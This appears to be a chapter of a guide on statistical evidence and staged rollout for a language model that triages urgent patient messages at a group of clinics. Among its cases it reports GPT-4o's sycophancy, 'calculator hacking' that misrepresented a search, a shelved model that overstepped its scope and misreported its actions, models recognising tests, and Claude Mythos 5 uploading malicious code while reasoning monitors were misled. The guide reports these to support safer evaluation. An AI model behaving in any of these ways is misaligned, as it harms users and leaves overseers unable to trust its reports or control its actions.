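Some failures must be so rare that no practical test can show they are rare enough. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, they would have to be driven 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

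Estimating the rate takes more data than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths to estimate a death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years of driving. The clinics would also need 96 misses to estimate their miss rate with the same precision. If that rate were 1%, they would need about 9,600 urgent messages, which the whole group would receive in 48 days.

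Engineers met this problem decades earlier in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one failure. They also examined models that predict how reliability improves as programmers fix faults. For one experimental program, finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the required reliability would have taken about 340,000 years.

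Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, offer a useful rule for someone with no other evidence. After a period *t*₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further period *t* without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. If the clinics' model has flagged 300 urgent messages in a row, it has about a 50% chance of flagging all of the next 300, which will reach the group within a day and a half.

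Aviation's strict requirements follow from the size of the fleet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. Most uses of language models can tolerate a much higher failure rate, and testing is practical for them. Kalra and Paddock found that even for cars, a few million miles without injuries or crashes could be enough to show that the rates of both are acceptable.

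### Counting what people knew before the test

Strigini, quoted in Derek Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety. Engineers often have other evidence, such as checks on the design, which Bayesian statistics can combine with test results. But the assessor must first say how likely each possible failure rate is, and when failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on that initial guess.

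Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* is at least

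θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set ε at one hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars' death rate is no higher than ε needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are no worse than human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. If the clinics were 90% sure that their model missed no more than 0.1% of urgent messages, they could show a miss rate below 1% with 83 urgent messages instead of 299. If they were 10% sure, they would need 569.

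The reduction in testing is justified only if the clinics have a good reason for being 90% sure. Zhao and colleagues consider cars with a simple backup system that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. Nobody can verify a language model in that way. The clinics could add a simple rule that flags every message containing "chest pain" and check it thoroughly, but it would miss emergencies that patients describe in other words. Impressive results from another hospital are not enough either, as Epic's sepsis model showed.

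The method also cannot support any claim stricter than ε, however long the test runs, and it can require much more evidence once failures occur. In one example with 43 deaths, it required 79 billion miles, about 16 times as many as Kalra and Paddock's approach.

Small doubts about a new site can also add a lot of testing. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the company wants to use it in another. If the company is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, no more testing is needed. If the company is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million miles of testing, and if it is 80% sure, the car needs another 170 million.

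These calculations assume that every mile carries the same independent risk. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to trials that may influence one another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes further extensions, including ones that carry evidence from one version of a system to the next.

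### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

The methods so far count each answer as a success or a failure, but a language model provides more information because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. A model is less likely to miss a message it flags 99.9% of the time than one it flags 60% of the time, even if it flagged both in the test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict what a model will do in a much larger deployment. They proceed in three steps:

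1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability *q* that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, either by reading the model's own probabilities or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *q*), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are, and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

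The line works because extreme values from many different distributions follow the same pattern. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably never have shown the behaviour.

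Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models, with machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of their forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution.

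A margin of error of a factor of ten is narrow enough for deciding whether a danger needs attention, but too wide for the clinics, which care about the difference between two misses a day and 20. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts, and Jones and colleagues tested them on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They assumed that people would send the same kinds of prompt in the test and the deployment.

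Several later methods sample failures more often than they naturally occur, then correct for the difference. If a tester includes one kind of prompt ten times as often as users send it, each failure on those prompts counts as a tenth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to answers by altering a model's activations to make harmful ones more likely. It estimates probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on prompts that tend to cause errors. It found that failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that all scored above 99.9%.

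Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long answer, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. A tester can estimate each 10% from a modest sample. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built with another language model, and the estimates changed substantially when the researchers changed that distribution. They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

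### Replaying real conversations

To estimate what users will see, a tester needs real user messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. The share of bad replies is a forecast that OpenAI can check after release.

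When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times, the forecasts got the direction right in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for tests built from difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

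Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Replaying real conversations does help with another problem: models can often recognise a test. The confidence limits above all assume that a model fails as often in the test as in use. If it behaves more carefully when it detects a test, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It identified 98.9 to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ones. The rates for replayed conversations were close to those for real use. A model that recognises a test may not act differently in it, but testers can avoid the doubt by making tests look like real use. This gives the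 clinics another reason to use real messages with the daily prompt.

### When everyone relies on the same model

Sharing a model makes failures happen together without changing their expected number. Suppose 20 clinics each use a model that has a 1% chance in a given year of developing a fault that makes it overlook strokes. If the models are unrelated, there is an 18% chance that at least one clinic has the fault that year, and almost no chance that all of them do. If the clinics share one model, there is a 1% chance that all 20 have the fault at once. The expected number of affected clinics is 0.2 in both cases, but neighbouring clinics cannot help each other if they all have the same fault.

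Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm may choose better with a shared algorithm than with its own less accurate judgement. But if every firm uses the algorithm, they all overlook the same good applicants and can end up with worse employees overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that this loss is limited in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the danger there is not grave, but it doesn't establish how large the loss could be in other models. Neither result applies directly to the clinics, because they don't compete for patients' messages.

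An obvious remedy is to have a second model check the first. If each model misses 10% of urgent messages and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.75, both miss

0.1² + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 7.8%

so the second model adds little. High correlations are plausible even between models from different companies. Kim and colleagues address the problem in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, and errors in forecasting may not behave like errors in triage.

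Copies of one model are even worse as independent checks. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of agents running on the same model. Ten such agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, close to what the formula for clustered messages gives.

People and models can also fail on the same cases. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. A vague message about feeling "a bit odd" may mislead both the model and a tired nurse. The clinics should therefore measure how often nurses catch the messages that the model missed, rather than assume the rate is 95% because nurses catch 95% of urgent messages in general.

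A shared model has the large advantage that the clinics can pool their messages into one strong test and correct a fault everywhere at once. With 20 different models, they would need 20 tests, each with 299 urgent messages, to show the same miss rate for every model. For a small group of clinics, one well-tested model with nurses checking its output is probably safer than 20 poorly tested ones.

### What the clinics' test would support

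Suppose the clinics label 750 messages from each site, 15,000 in all, and find 300 urgent messages. The model misses six of the urgent ones. The best estimate of the miss rate is 2%, or four misses a day across the group, and the 95% upper limit is 3.9%, or about eight a day.

If nurses catch 95% of those misses in time, even eight misses a day would leave one uncaught every two or three days. The clinics must compare that rate with the delays patients already face, because a nurse working through an unsorted queue also reaches some urgent messages late. If the flags clearly shorten the average wait and nurses keep catching about 95% of the misses, the evidence supports using the flags to reorder a queue that nurses read promptly and in full.

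The same result rules out letting unflagged messages wait. That use required a miss rate of about 0.05%, or an expected 0.15 misses in 300 messages, but the model missed six. Labelling more messages would only measure the miss rate more precisely, so the clinics would need a better model.

The clinics also need more evidence for Spanish messages. If a tenth of the urgent messages are in Spanish, the test contains only 30, and even if the model catches all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 9.5%. To lower that limit to 3.9%, as for the whole test, the clinics need 76 urgent Spanish messages with no misses. They can get the other 46 by labelling about 2,300 more Spanish messages. Until they have done so, Spanish messages should go straight to a nurse.

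## Widening the deployment in stages and narrowing it again

The clinics' test on old messages supports using the flags to reorder a queue, as long as nurses read the whole queue promptly. The clinics still don't know whether the system works as well on live messages, or whether nurses will become careless once they see flags every day. Switching the flags on at all 20 clinics would answer both questions, but if the system worked less well or nurses became careless, patients at every clinic would suffer.

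Software companies often release a new version to a few users first, which they call a canary release. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied this practice for models whose inputs change over time. In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages, from development on past data to a randomised trial and continued monitoring. The clinics have finished testing on past data and can divide the remaining work into four stages.

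| Stage | Evidence it yields | Who bears the risk | What the clinics must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the model reads live messages, but nobody sees the flags | Accuracy on live messages | All patients, if their messages leak | An acceptable miss rate, with no group of patients far worse off |
| Supervised release at two clinics | What nurses do with the flags | Patients at two clinics | Urgent messages wait less, and nurses still read the unflagged ones |
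| More clinics, with the same supervision | Whether the results hold with other patients and staff | Patients at each clinic that joins | A miss rate of about 0.05%, and strong reason to trust everyone who handled the weights |
| Less supervision: unflagged messages may wait | Whether patients come to harm | Anyone whose urgent message gets no flag | Continued good results, from a random sample that nurses still read promptly |

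The clinics' current model cannot go past the third stage, because it missed six of 300 urgent messages.

### Silent running

A silent trial can expose a non-medical fault in a model. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from its original dataset. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients without showing the predictions to the clinicians treating them. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

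The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Adjusting for both raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. They retrained the model with the additional data, and it scored 0.91 on a further group of patients.

The clinics could have a similar problem if their messaging system removes line breaks from live messages but not from the archive. A test on archived messages would not reveal the problem.

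Silent running also needs reliable answers to compare with the model's. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported accuracy, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians on site had found. In the clinics' trial, nurses read every message as usual and record whether it is urgent. A clinician then reviews every disagreement between nurse and model, plus a random sample of the agreements, because both may miss the same urgent message.

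Since silent running doesn't affect anyone's care, all the clinics can start it at once. Together they receive 299 urgent messages within two days, enough to rule out a 1% miss rate if the model misses none. One clinic alone would need thirty days to receive that many. The group should still continue for a few weeks, because two days may not include a Monday backlog or a flu outbreak.

### When to continue and when to stop

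Six misses in 300 are compatible with a true miss rate of 1% and with one of 3%. Across the group, a 1% rate would mean two misses a day and a 3% rate would mean six. Suppose the medical director would accept 1% for a supervised release but not 3%. The clinics want to know as soon as possible which rate is closer to the truth, but looking at the results early invalidates an ordinary test's error guarantees, as Holmes and Walker point out in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026).

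Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, allows a check after every message. It keeps a running score of how much better one miss rate explains the results than the other. After *n* urgent messages and *k* misses, the score is

*S* = *k* ln(0.03/0.01) + (*n* − *k*) ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 1.099*k* − 0.0204(*n* − *k*)

Each miss raises the score by 1.099, and each correct flag lowers it by 0.0204. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or about ±2.944. The clinics continue the rollout if the score falls to −2.944, stop it if the score reaches +2.944, and otherwise keep counting.

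| Misses so far | Continue the rollout after this many urgent messages | Stop if the misses occur within this many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 200 | – |
| 2 | 254 | – |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |

The test could therefore end within a day if there are no misses in 145 urgent messages, or within hours if there are three misses in the first 20. If the true miss rate is 1%, the test needs about 290 urgent messages on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 520.

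A run of 145 messages without a miss is about 19 times as likely if the miss rate is 1% as if it is 3%, but it does not prove that the rate is below 1%. A model with a miss rate of 1.5% would still have an 11% chance of flagging all 145, and the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 2%. If the true rate is 2%, the test will stop the rollout about 60% of the time and let it continue otherwise. The clinics should therefore choose two rates that would lead them to different decisions, and accept that the test is unreliable for rates in between.

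### From two clinics to 20

A supervised release shows how nurses respond to the flags, but two clinics provide little evidence about how well nurses catch the model's mistakes. The two clinics receive about 560 urgent messages in four weeks, and a model with a 2% miss rate would miss about 11 of them. Even if the nurses catch all 11 in time, they could still be overlooking as many as 24% of the model's misses. To show that nurses overlook no more than 5%, the clinics would need 59 misses, all caught. That takes about 2,950 urgent messages, which two clinics would receive in five months and the whole group in 15 days.

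This is a good reason to add clinics before reducing supervision. The group can draw lots to decide which clinics join first, then compare waiting times at clinics with and without flags during the same weeks. If enthusiastic clinics went first, any better results might come from their staff rather than the flags.

Robotaxis show how far evidence from older sites applies to a new one. Waymo (2023), which operates driverless taxis, reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles with no human driver. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven about 81 million such miles in Phoenix, 67 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 52 million in Los Angeles, 16 million in Austin and 5 million in Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94%,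 which implies about three such crashes instead of 50. Even with so few crashes, the reduction is at least 84% at 95% confidence if the estimate for human drivers is right.

Atlanta's own record is much weaker evidence. If human drivers crash at the same rate there as in the other cities, they would have about 1.2 serious crashes in 5.4 million miles. Cars no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of driving that far without one. Confidence about serious crashes in Atlanta therefore depends mainly on how closely its roads resemble those of the cities where the cars were deployed earlier.

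Waymo had extended the total to more than 270 million miles by the end of June. That is still slightly short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, although the research has passed peer review and the company reports crashes to federal authorities. The clinics should publish their results too, separately for each site, so that a strong average doesn't hide how little they know about the newest site.

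### Two release decisions at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well.

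A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and believes this helped weaken the training signal that had limited sycophancy. User approval was therefore a poor test for a fault that training on it may have caused. For the same reason, the clinics should not judge the flags by whether nurses like them. A nurse may like a model because it raises few false flags, and not notice the urgent messages it misses.

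OpenAI began the release on a Thursday and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but, according to safety head Saachi Jain, fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose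 its actions. Jain said it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify these evaluations, so outsiders cannot judge how large the decline was.

This time OpenAI did not let improvements elsewhere make up for a failure on scope and honesty. Stopping was also much easier before release, because no customer depended on the model yet.

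### Limits that do not depend on the model

Written limits on a deployment are not enough. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find secret information on a fictional target. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

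In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, it still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. The company believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

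The clinics face a much smaller danger because a model that sorts messages has no tools for attacking anyone. But the same kind of mistake could widen their deployment without anyone deciding to. If a technician copies the settings from a clinic that has joined to one that hasn't, nurses at the second clinic will start seeing flags before anyone has trained them.

The clinics can use the credential for their messaging system to keep the software from flagging messages too early. During silent running, the credential lets the software read messages but not flag them. Each clinic's manager grants permission to flag only when that clinic joins. Software outside the model enforces the written domain in the same way.

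A technician then has to test the limits from inside by trying to open an outside website from the model's machine and to flag a message at a clinic that hasn't joined. Both attempts should fail, and the technician repeats them after every change to the system.

Monitoring should not depend on the model's own account either. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Its live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. For the clinics, a log of network connections and changes to the queue is better evidence than any explanation from the model.

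### Changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. This is slow for AI models, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get approval for specific future changes along with the device itself. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

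- **A description of the changes.** They should be few, specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use.
- **A protocol for making them.** It covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the pass marks and how the manufacturer will inform users. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not make the change.
- **An assessment of their effects.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

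The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. Comparing it only with the version it replaces would allow small losses to accumulate. If each update were allowed to lose half a percentage point of sensitivity, ten updates could take a model from 98% to 93% without any update failing the comparison.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan may need a new submission and can face legal action. But FDA authorisation is not strong evidence that a device helps patients. HealthDay (2026) describes a study that found researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness.

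A lawyer would have to decide whether the clinics' system is a medical device. Even if it isn't, the clinics can write a similar plan. They might allow routine engine updates in advance, provided the new version misses no more test messages than either the original or the current one. Using the model for children would need a new decision.

### What reopens the decision

Some changes happen outside any plan. The clinics don't have to start again each time, because much of their earlier evidence may still apply.

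| Event | Evidence that survives | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Labelled messages; checks on unchanged packages | File, lineage and trigger tests; accuracy; silent running |
| Changed package | Lineage and scans of the weights | Package checks; accuracy with the new package |
| Warning about the base model | Accuracy on ordinary messages; file and package checks | Tests for the reported fault; the decision to trust the maker |
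| Drift in the messages | Checks on the file, packages and maker; accuracy on kinds of message that have not changed | Accuracy on the new kinds of message |
| New group of users | Checks on the file, packages and maker; accuracy for existing patients | Silent running and the nurses' trial with the new group |

Labelled messages become less useful each time the clinics reuse them. If the clinics choose the best of ten versions by its score on the same 300 urgent messages, chance has probably raised the winner's score a little. The clinics should add newly labelled messages before each comparison.

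Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the messages or in what counts as urgent. The clinics can watch for it by tracking the share of messages the model flags, the mix of languages and the typical message length. A change in any of these is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that the model has become worse. In a flu outbreak, for example, the model may receive many more messages about coughs and still sort them well. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes newer methods that respond only to changes that worsen a model's performance, and other methods whose guarantees still hold when someone checks the results continuously.

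Drift also makes it harder to compare two versions. If the old version ran in June and the new one in January, winter illness could explain the difference in their results. The clinics should run the new version silently beside the old one, on the same messages.

The best direct evidence of drift is a nurse marking an unflagged message as urgent. If nurses could leave unflagged messages for later, the clinics would lose much of this evidence just as the model's mistakes became more dangerous. Nurses would therefore have to keep reading a random sample promptly. A sample of a tenth of all messages would include about 20 urgent ones a day, so collecting 145 would take just over a week.

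*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor, change or retire their models in practice. Without a proven routine to copy, the clinics should practise their own.

### How to roll back

The clinics keep the last approved model file, engine, template and lock file on their central server. When something goes wrong, they take these steps:

1. Switch off the flags at the affected clinics, which returns the queue to order of arrival.
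2. Have nurses read every message still waiting, oldest first, because the fault may have pushed urgent ones down the queue.
3. Restore the last approved version, check its hashes and run the full set of test messages.
4. Run it silently before switching the flags on again.

The previous version is not always safe to restore. If the problem is a security flaw in the engine, the older engine may have it too. If the warning concerns the base model, every earlier version built on that base is suspect. The clinics would then use the second model they have tested, or let nurses work without flags.

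Narrowing the deployment is often enough. If the model starts missing urgent messages in Spanish, the clinics can move all Spanish messages to the front of the queue, unsorted, and keep using the flags for English. If the fault appears at one clinic, they can switch off the flags there while they check whether the others are affected.

### The cost of waiting

Every stage delays the benefit to people the model would help. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a model that screens messages to a national telehealth company for signs of suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and other crises. The median wait for a crisis specialist to assess a message was nine hours before the company introduced the model, and the daily median ranged from 8 to 13 minutes afterwards. In one month of 102,471 messages, the model detected 98% of the crises. Other changes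 may have contributed to the shorter waits, but if most of the improvement came from the model, an extra month of testing would have left many people in danger for hours longer.

The same is true of robotaxis. Waymo estimated that its cars prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days when they were driving over four million miles a week. If that is right, taking the fleet off the road for two months would lead to seven or eight more such crashes.

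The clinics can compare the two risks roughly. Suppose good flags would prevent one serious harm in every 1,000 urgent messages, or 1.4 a week across the group. Suppose also that a faulty model would cause three extra serious harms a week and run for two weeks before anyone noticed. If *P* is the probability that the model is faulty, releasing it now costs an expected 6*P* harms, and waiting a week to find out costs 1.4(1 − *P*). The costs are equal when

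*P* = 1.4 / (1.4 + 6) ≈ 19%

Waiting is better if the clinics think the probability of a fault is above the break-even point and the extra week would reveal the fault. If good monitoring would detect the fault in two days instead of two weeks, the possible harm falls from 6 to about 0.9 and the break-even probability rises to about 62%, so quick detection and rollback can justify an earlier release. Releasing at only two clinics first reduces the possible harm further, but delays the benefit for the other 18.

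Delay harms some patients more than others. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* reports that message backlogs are concentrated at US practices serving areas with too few doctors, and that these practices are often short of staff to sort messages. Their patients may gain the most from an early release, but they are also at greater risk if nobody has tested the model on messages like theirs. The clinics should include such sites in silent running from the first day and, if the results are good, put them among the first to receive the flags.
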